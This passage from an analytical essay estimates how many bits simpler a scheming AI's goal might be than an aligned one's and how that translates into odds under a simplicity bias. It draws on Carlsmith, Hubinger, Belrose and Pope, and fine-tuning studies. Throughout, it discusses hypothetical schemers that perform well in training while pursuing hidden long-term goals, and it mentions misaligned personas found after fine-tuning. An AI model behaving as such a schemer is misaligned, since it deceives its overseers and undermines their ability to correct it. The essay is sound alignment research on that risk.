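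Recent experiments give some support to the idea that training can add a new disposition as a small, separable change. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 18 language models and split each adapter's effect into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, and 88% on four traits, which required answering in a particular language, persona or format.

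They then trained only one fixed list of numbers for each layer, which they added to the network's internal activity on every input. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the lists contain about 40,000 numbers in total, while the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million. Since the lists are the same for every input, the original model must compute every difference between its answers to different inputs. Similarly, a constant change might supply a schemer's motivation, while its existing knowledge determines when to cooperate.

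However, the two parts overlap in what they do. When Gröger and colleagues removed the constant part, the models still retained 61% of the improvement on the tasks and 33% on the traits. The constant part also did less well, at 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary code or lookup table that pretraining could not have taught it.

David and colleagues found a similar mixture of structure and overlap. They trained adapters on mathematics problems with correct answers but explanations taken from other problems. This training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%, and compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%. Much of the damage lay in the adapter's strongest directions of change, but removing those directions did not explain the whole recovery. Shrinking the adapter also helped.

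A persona or an answer format is much easier to test than a long-term goal, which may not show in any single answer. These experiments make it plausible that a goal could be a short addition to a model that already has the relevant concepts. They do not test whether a schemer's goal would be a shorter addition than a saint's.

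## How many bits simpler could a schemer's goal be?

Nobody has measured how much shorter a schemer's goal is than a saint's. The existing estimates come from thought experiments and range from about 0 bits to thousands. They differ mainly in how much of the intended goal they assume a model could take from its world model rather than store separately.

### The cost of storing a concept

Carlsmith starts with an upper limit on the cost of storing a concept such as honesty. A model like GPT-4 has around a trillion parameters and seems to understand a very large number of concepts. Suppose that at most 1% of its parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. The average cost is then at most

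10¹² × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁶ parameters

If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out would save 999,999 parameters. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, since an unabridged English dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the average would fall to 20,000 parameters per concept. An unusually complex concept could still take more.

A million parameters could hold millions of bits, but Carlsmith sets this figure aside because every candidate model has to store the concept anyway. The models can differ only in how many extra bits they need to turn the concept into a goal.

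He also notes that a million parameters is only a millionth of the model's capacity. Whether this matters depends on why training favours simple goals. If simple goals help by freeing parameters for other work, saving such a small share hardly matters. If the advantage comes from the prior over functions, it depends on the number of bits saved, however large the model is.

### The cost of pointing to a concept

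Hubinger sometimes describes a goal as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever is at a certain place in the world model. To estimate how long a pointer might be, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. There are 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address. If the simplest non-schemer goal has an address of average length, a schemer's goal can be at most about 50 bits shorter.

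The exact number of concepts makes little difference, because doubling it adds only one bit to each address. Ten thousand concepts would need addresses of about 13 bits, and a trillion would need about 40. 2⁵⁰ is generous for single concepts, since it allows about 1,000 concepts for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model. It is roughly the number of three-word phrases that a 100,000-word vocabulary can form.

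If every address has the same length, the schemer saves nothing. For the difference to approach 50 bits, a schemer's goal must have one of a few very short addresses. Shortening some addresses lengthens the others, but only slightly. For example, giving one concept a 5-bit address uses 1/32 of the available codes and adds about 0.05 bits to each of the others.

Carlsmith uses a numbered database to illustrate how some concepts could take more bits to point to than others. Concepts that take fewer parameters to store come earlier in the database. "Pleasure" might take 23 parameters and be at location 15, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, might take 10,000 parameters and be at location 125,355. Writing down location n takes about log₂ n bits, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes about 13 more bits than pointing to pleasure.

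He then places the specified goal at location 12,634 and reward on the episode at 35,364, and imagines that some goals at locations 1 to 100 could motivate scheming. The schemer's advantage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two locations:

| Non-schemer's goal | Schemer's goal at location 1 | At location 100 | At location 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goal (12,634) | 13.6 bits | 7.0 bits | 1.3 bits |
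| Reward on the episode (35,364) | 15.1 bits | 8.5 bits | 2.8 bits |

These figures leave out the bits needed to mark where each number ends. One simple code does this by putting a row of 0s in front of the number to show its length. Location 100 then takes 13 bits and location 12,634 takes 27, so the difference is 14 bits instead of 7. More efficient codes give results closer to 7, so the choice of code can change the answer by several bits.

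The locations are invented, so the table isn't evidence about real models, but it does show how slowly the difference in bits grows. To save 20 bits, a schemer's goal would have to be about a million times nearer the start of the list than the competing goal.

### Would simple concepts have short addresses?

A neural network has no numbered list of concepts, and Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on imagining one. Even if we do imagine one, a concept that takes more parameters to store need not be harder to point to. The instruction "go for that" could be as short for wabi-sabi as for pleasure.

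An efficient filing system would give the shortest addresses to the concepts used most often, whether or not they are simple to store. Carlsmith observes that "threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more in human evolution. Similarly, a model may most easily turn into goals the concepts most relevant to its training, which include the specified goal and reward. If this moved the specified goal from location 12,634 to location 50, its address would be one bit shorter than that of a schemer's goal at location 100.

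A schemer's goal could also involve a concept that was prominent in training, such as gold. But there are fewer concepts of this kind, and the simplest of them might not be especially simple.

The path that training takes could reduce the advantage further. In one scenario in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a model first learns rough goals that correlate with reward. Training then makes one of them long-term, and the model becomes a schemer. After that, it performs equally well whether its goal is gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change, apart from any general pressure towards simpler weights. The schemer would keep whatever goal it had, which might be at location 5,000 rather than location 1.

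In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk objects that an aligned model could use the same pointer as a schemer. To do well in training, a schemer has to plan around the training objective, so its world model must contain that objective and some way of referring to it. An aligned model with the same world model could use this pointer to specify its own goal, which would then be about as short as the schemer's.

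Hubinger's talk suggests the reply that a schemer need not store a reference to the training objective, because it works out what training rewards each time it runs. An aligned model can reason this way too, but its weights still have to determine what it is trying to find out. The reply is most convincing if the stored world model is compact and the network derives most of its knowledge as it runs. Current language models already store many human concepts and facts about how AI training works, so Kirk's objection is more persuasive for them.

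### Why the difference could be much larger

Hubinger argues that an accurate pointer to a complicated goal may itself be long. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the duckling sees a human first. Similarly, an AI might take its goal to be whatever a certain computer records, whatever a certain person says, or whatever the head of the company says. If training includes cases where these differ, an aligned model has to store enough information to pick out the right one.

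The pointer's length in bits depends on how much detail it needs. Choosing one reading out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but settling 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions about what the developers want takes 1,000 bits. A schemer whose goal is paperclips stores none of these answers and works them out when it needs them.

Hubinger says it is unclear how large the gap is in bits. He thinks developers might overcome a gap of 10 bits quite easily, while a gap of 10,000 might require a fundamental change in training. In reply to a comment, he adds that a gap of only 1 or 2 bits in either direction would surprise him for almost any training setup.

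These bits measure how strongly developers would have to push to make training favour a non-schemer. They do not directly estimate ΔK, because the push required depends on everything that affects which model training produces, including how many schemers there are and how much computation each model needs. A gap of 10,000 bits in this sense need not mean that a schemer's goal is 10,000 bits shorter.

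The argument also assumes training so thorough that an aligned model needs exactly the right goal. With less thorough training, a somewhat inaccurate pointer would work equally well. The simplest alternative to the schemer might then be a model whose goal is gold things in general, and the schemer's simplicity advantage over that model would be smaller than its advantage over a saint.

The database picture can also produce larger differences if the intended goal combines several concepts. If helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty each need a pointer to a location near 12,634, the three pointers take about 41 bits, or 34 more than one pointer to location 100. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "kludges" of several motivations, some of which may be active only in certain situations, that together earn maximum reward. Ten pointers of the same length would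 take about 136 bits, before counting the rules for combining them. But a reward seeker needs only one pointer, so the schemer's advantage over the simplest alternative could remain small.

The difference may also be large because describing a safe goal could take an enormous amount of information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that if a highly capable agent pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, its designers would have to supply a prohibitively large number of bits about their preferences to make that objective safe. They measure this information as the mutual information between the designer's true preferences and the objective the agent receives, which sets a minimum length for any message that conveys the objective.

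This fits Hubinger's view that a goal stored in full would be very long, but it does not show that a pointer to the goal would also be long. Marklund and colleagues assume that, once the true preferences are fixed, the agent's objective doesn't depend on the environment, but a pointer can use what the model has learned about people from its environment. Their measure also differs from description length. For example, a reward function computed by a randomly initialised network contains no information about human preferences, but describing it exactly could take billions of bits.

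### When the intended goal is already simple

Hubinger himself expects little or no difference in simplicity for some goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, so once a model can do that, the goal of minimising prediction error should be almost trivial to encode. They conclude that this goal is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

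Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that a predictor needs a "camera", a rule that connects the world to the text it is predicting. The rule might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and it must also cover unusual cases, such as when several sources could have produced the text. A schemer can work out this kind of rule as it runs, but it needs a camera for its own goal, perhaps one that counts paperclips. The researchers therefore expect the relative complexity of the predictor and the schemer to depend mainly on which camera is simpler. They suggest that developers could narrow any gap by collecting the training data as simply as possible.

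Later training can widen the gap again. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a particular kind of helpful behaviour. A model that still works by prediction then has to encode which kind of agent to predict, and Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think this could take more bits than encoding a simple goal of its own.

Carlsmith is puzzled by the claim that prediction error is an especially simple goal, because he doesn't see why it should be much simpler than reward on the episode. If reward is equally simple, a schemer has almost no advantage over a reward seeker, even when the developers' specified goal is complicated.

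The difference can also be small when the specified goal is concrete. A saint that wants gold coins during the episode and a schemer that wants them over all time both use the concept of a gold coin. Their goals differ only in time span, and it isn't obvious which span is simpler to encode. Hubinger says that making a goal long-term is a short and simple modification. Kirk is less sure, because some goals make sense only at a certain time. For example, a tendency to start wrapping up a task is useful only near the end of an episode.

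### How small a change can redirect a model?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate ΔK directly, but fine-tuning experiments can help put an upper limit on it. A schemer's goal can't take fewer than 0 bits, so ΔK can't exceed the number of bits needed to give the same model the intended goal. If a short change were enough to install the intended goal, ΔK would also be small.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest programs that bring a language model to a given score on a task. A program might contain a prompt, training examples or a small adapter. It can also use the model's weights and standard Python libraries, which don't count toward its length. They used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text to which the model assigned high probability took few bits.

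Some of these programs were very short. One program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

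Instruction following is the task closest to an assistant's intended goal, and it took much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the change.

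These lengths are again only upper limits, and they are too large to show whether ΔK is 5 bits or 50. Two goals that each take 4,000 bits to install could have shortest descriptions that are almost equal in length or that differ by thousands of bits.

The results for post-trained models suggest that ΔK could even be negative. If a model already has the intended goal, keeping it takes no further description, while a schemer's goal would take more. This assumes that post-training instilled the intended goal, which good behaviour alone can't establish.

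Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training 13 numbers (208 bits), and found that training even one number raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. The size of an update therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model learns. Larger models needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance. If the same is true of goals, the maximum possible ΔK may be smaller in larger models.

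Broad changes in character may also take few bits to specify. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning and found several features, or patterns of activity, that corresponded to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Picking one feature from a million would take about 20 bits, plus a few more to say how strongly to activate it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, so the change seems easy to make in both directions.

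A post from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that such changes might be common because a bias towards simple solutions leads models to change their whole personality instead of learning a specific skill. These findings make it plausible that a few dozen bits could redirect a model's motivation, although a toxic persona is quite unlike a schemer's long-term goal.

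### A working range

For a model that already has the relevant concepts, a reasonable range for ΔK is 0 to 50 bits. If a single pointer can pick out the intended goal, 5 to 15 bits seems a fair guess, though that guess rests mostly on Carlsmith's invented database. ΔK is more likely to be near 0, and could be slightly negative, when the intended goal is simple or prominent in training. If the model has to store many separate details of what its developers want, as Hubinger's argument allows, ΔK could reach hundreds or thousands of bits.

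## What odds would those bits give in favour of schemers?

If a schemer's goal is 7 bits simpler than a saint's, the odds in the schemer's favour are 128 to 1 at a slope of 1 but only 1.6 to 1 at a slope of 0.1. If it is 50 bits simpler, the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1 at a slope of 1 and 32 to 1 at a slope of 0.1. These figures compare only two individual goals. When whole classes of goals compete, a shallow slope can help schemers instead of hurting them.

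### From bits to odds

Rearranging the formula for the odds gives the number of bits that a schemer's goal has to save:

ΔK = log₂(odds) / a

| Slope a | Bits for 10 to 1 | Bits for 100 to 1 | Bits for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 66 | 100 |

The two figures taken from Carlsmith's examples, 7 bits for his invented database and a maximum of 50 bits for a pointer, give these odds:

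| Slope a | 7 bits | 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 to 1 | 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 34 million to 1 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 to 1 | 33,000 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The top row has the most experimental support, because small networks with ordinary weights have a slope of about 1 per true bit. The lower rows apply if training, network size or the step from functions to goals weakens the bias.

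Carlsmith uses the 50-bit figure to suggest that the schemer's advantage is very small. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Under a prior over functions, though, that share doesn't matter, and 50 bits would be decisive at a slope of 1. The slope would have to be below 0.02 to keep the odds under 2 to 1.

There are also several alternatives to a schemer, and the simplest of them reduces its probability most. Suppose that the schemer's goal is 7 bits simpler than the saint's, 8.5 bits simpler than a reward seeker's and 3 bits simpler than that of a model that wants gold things in general. At a slope of 1, the schemer's probability is 88%, and nearly all the rest is on the model that wants gold things. At a slope of 0.3, the schemer's probability is 52%.

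### Averaging over an uncertain slope

Nobody knows the slope for the models that developers train, so an estimate has to average the probability, not the odds, over several possible slopes.

Suppose a schemer's goal is 20 bits simpler than a saint's, and that slopes of 1 and 0.1 are equally likely. At a slope of 1, the odds in favour of the schemer are about a million to 1, a probability of 99.9999%. At a slope of 0.1, they are 4 to 1, or 80%. The average probability is 90%, so the overall odds are 9 to 1.

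Averaging the odds gives inconsistent answers. The average odds for the schemer are about 500,000 to 1. The odds for the saint are 1 to a million in one case and 1 to 4 in the other, which average to about 1 to 8, or 8 to 1 for the schemer. Averaging the slopes also fails, since the average slope of 0.55 gives odds of about 2,000 to 1.

In this example the saint's 10% comes almost entirely from the possibility that the slope is shallow. More generally, suppose there is a 10% chance that description length makes no difference. The saint's probability is then at least 5%, so no number of bits can raise the schemer's odds above 19 to 1. Very high odds therefore require great confidence that the slope is not shallow, as well as a large difference in description length.

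Either goal's probability may also be well below the bound, as it is for some simple outputs in most of the maps tested. Suppose that this shifts the odds by 10 bits towards the schemer, by 10 bits towards the saint, or not at all, with equal probability. In the 20-bit example, the schemer's probability stays above 99.9% at a slope of 1 but falls from 80% to 60% at a slope of 0.1. The average over the two slopes is now 80%, or odds of 4:1. The shift matters more for a 7-bit advantage, where the odds fall from 128:1 to about 2.3:1 even at a slope of 1.

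A ten-bit shift is plausible for whole functions, since two equally simple RNA structures differed in probability by about 9 bits, but nobody has measured the equivalent for goals. Even if the simplest goal that motivates scheming is improbable, that would not necessarily make schemers improbable, because another goal that is almost as simple may not be.

### Totals over whole classes

The probability that training produces some schemer or other is a total over every goal that could motivate scheming. As Mingard and colleagues note, the number of strings with complexity K grows as 2^K. If goals follow the same pattern and each has a weight of 2^(−aK), the total weight of all goals with complexity K is

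2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

At a slope of 1, the number of goals grows as fast as the probability of each goal falls, so every level of complexity has the same total probability. This is the flat distribution that appeared in networks with ordinary weights. Above 1, the few simplest goals have most of the probability, while below 1 the many complex goals together are more probable than the few simple ones. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the 30-bit goals together are 32 times as probable as the 20-bit goals.

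Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be using the simplest model in a class, or alternatively the number of models, as a rough guide to the total probability of the class. The two guides can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a saint has only one possible goal, with a 14-bit description, and that every other goal of 7 to 50 bits motivates scheming. Ignoring the bits that mark where a description ends, the odds against the saint are:

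| Slope a | One 7-bit schemer goal | All schemer goals together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 to 1 | 720,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 15 billion to 1 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 to 1 | 1.6 trillion to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 200 trillion to 1 |

A shallow slope weakens the argument from the simplest schemer and strengthens the one from the number of possible schemers. At a slope of 0.5, about 98% of the schemers' total comes from goals of 40 bits or more, so the simplicity of the simplest goal barely affects the result.

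The numbers in the right-hand column depend on assumptions that favour schemers. The least plausible is that a saint has only one possible goal. A saint could want gold coins on the episode and also slightly prefer shiny ones, or have some other quirk that never affects its score. If such details can vary freely, the number of non-scheming goals also doubles with each bit beyond the 14 that training requires. The odds are then about 19,000 to 1 at a slope of 1 and 16,000 to 1 at a slope of 0.1. The slope hardly changes the odds because it affects both classes equally at each level of complexity. The odds depend mainly on the proportion of goals at each level that motivate scheming.

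That proportion is also unknown. A goal has to be long-term, and gaining power later has to serve it better than any alternative. If only one in 10,000 of the other goals met these conditions, and models with the remaining goals did badly in training, the 19,000 to 1 odds would fall to about 2 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the slope describes the average probability at each level of complexity, whereas the simplicity-bias bound limits only the highest probability. It further assumes that the slope stays the same up to some maximum complexity, here 50 bits. If the slope is below 1, raising that maximum raises the total for schemers, so the answer depends on how complex a network's goal could be.

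### Belrose and Pope's objection

The strict form of what Carlsmith calls the counting argument is that far more goals lead to good scores through scheming than without it, so training will probably select a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024) try to debunk the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

They start with a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this argument, training should produce networks that overfit. For a network trained on 992 four-digit additions, the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. The share of them that get even half of the new problems right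 is too small for standard software to calculate.

Yet networks trained on this task do generalise. Wider networks can represent more functions, so the same argument implies they should generalise worse, but Belrose and Pope point out that they usually generalise better. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, so bad networks can be found.

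Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer depends on how one draws the chord at random. Choosing two random endpoints gives 1/3, a random point along a radius gives 1/2, and a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4.

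Drawing a neural network's parameters at random is a specific method of choosing a function, and it makes some functions much more likely than others. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a properly weighted count of functions predicts generalisation.

The seven-input networks allow a rough check. A complex function has a probability of about 2^(−64) of fitting 64 yes-or-no labels by accident, so training on 64 of the 128 inputs rules out nearly all such functions. Those that remain have a total prior probability of about 2^(−64). Suppose the correct function has a complexity of 30 bits. With ordinary weights, the 2³⁰ functions at that level of complexity share about 1/128 of the total probability, which gives the correct one a prior of about 2^(−37). It is then about 130 million times as probable as all the accidental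 fits together.

With a weight width of 8, the simplest functions have a prior of about 2^(−45). At the estimated slope of 0.66, a 30-bit function has a prior of about 2^(−65), so the network is roughly as likely to overfit as to find the correct function. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues, who attribute these networks' overfitting to a bias too weak to offset the growing number of complex functions.

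The counting argument for overfitting succeeds when the slope is shallow and fails when it is close to 1. Ordinary networks generalise well, which is evidence against a shallow slope for whole functions. Anyone who uses a shallow slope to support the counting argument for schemers has to explain why the slope would be shallow for goals but not for whole functions.

### Does the parallel with overfitting hold?

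At a slope of 1, training data affect the two counting arguments differently. Each extra label halves the number of complex functions that fit by accident, but it need not rule out any goal that motivates scheming, because a capable schemer gives the right answer whatever it ultimately wants. Steven Byrnes makes this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. The failure of the counting argument for overfitting therefore doesn't refute the one for schemers.

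Byrnes also argues that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same argument. "The goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". Equally, "the goal is" takes fewer bits to specify than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever happens to be in memory can fill the gap. The two arguments are equivalent only at a slope of 1, where leaving K bits unspecified allows 2^K goals, each with a weight of 2^(−K), so the total weight is unchanged. At a slope of a, the total changes by a factor of 2^((1−a)K).

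Byrnes limits the argument to AI systems powerful enough to scheme effectively, and he doubts that it describes current language models well. For weaker systems, data can rule out unwanted goals. Another commenter cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Many stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the AI learned the intended one.

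Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, this time of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could compute something very simple outside its training data, such as a constant, so a simplicity bias should favour overfitting. This parody seems weaker than the first. The network would still need to encode which inputs were in the training data, and specifying 992 random additions out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a program for ordinary addition. A schemer doesn't need such a list if it can use general knowledge to tell when it is in training.

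They also argue that the known biases of neural networks make schemers less likely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might be bad at the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. If these biases make schemers less probable than their description length suggests, the formula should include them as a number of bits below the line. Ten such bits would cancel a 10-bit advantage at a slope of 1.

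Belrose and Pope put the probability that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is about 10 bits against. If a schemer's goal were 7 bits simpler at a slope of 1, everything else would have to count 17 bits against it to reach that figure. Belrose and Pope don't make this calculation, and they reject its starting point because they see an AI's goals as a way of describing patterns in its behaviour, so there may be no separate goals to count or measure. Belrose later said it would be a shock if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments with LZ complexity strongly suggest some connection, at least for small networks, but they don't establish that program length is the right measure for goals.

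*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works. It gives the example that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A commenter replies that friendly goals occupy a tiny share of almost any space one might choose, unless someone builds specific information into the choice. Training does build in such information, and the disagreement is about how much of it affects the model's goals.

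### Would schemers want to maximise hydrogen?

Carlsmith suggests checking the simplicity argument against its predictions about schemers' goals. If training selects very strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. In his example, this is maximising hydrogen, even if training was entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions. Most accounts of scheming involve a goal with some connection to training, such as getting gold over all time.

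The check works best on pairs of goals. Suppose wanting hydrogen takes 10 fewer bits to describe than wanting gold over all time. At a slope of 1, a schemer that wants hydrogen is about 1,000 times as likely as one that wants gold. The same formula gives schemers their advantage over saints, so anyone who finds the hydrogen prediction absurd should also doubt that advantage. At a slope of 0.1, the odds are only 2 to 1, but a bias that weak would also barely favour schemers over saints.

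Proponents can answer that training on gold makes gold a simpler goal, but the same effect would simplify the goals of the alternatives to the schemer.

For the whole class of schemers, the prediction of an extremely simple goal requires a slope above 1. In the earlier example, with goals of 7 to 50 bits, the share of schemers whose goals take 9 bits or fewer would be:

| Slope a | Share with goals of 7 to 9 bits |
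|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | Less than one in a million |

At a slope of 1, a goal about hydrogen is more probable than any particular complex goal, but a typical schemer still has a fairly complex goal. Finding a schemer with a complex goal would therefore be strong evidence against a slope of 2 but almost no evidence against a slope of 1.

Strong selection for simplicity also undermines a schemer's reason to scheme. If training keeps replacing a model's goal with a simpler one however well the model performs, good performance doesn't protect the goal, and a model that understood this might not bother to scheme. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model could reason that it might already be the one training's biases favour, and should score well in case it is. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest available.

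One common explanation for simplicity bias is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses predicts better. This explanation applies less well to goals, because there is no correct final goal for a model to discover, so a simpler goal is not more accurate. But if the bias comes from the parameter-function map, it may affect goals whether or not this helps the model.

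The misaligned models studied so far don't resemble hydrogen maximisers. The toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found may take very few bits to specify in a model pretrained on a great deal of human writing. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong bias towards whatever is simple given the pretrained model, but equally compatible with a weak bias and a training path that happened to pass close to a persona the model had already learned.
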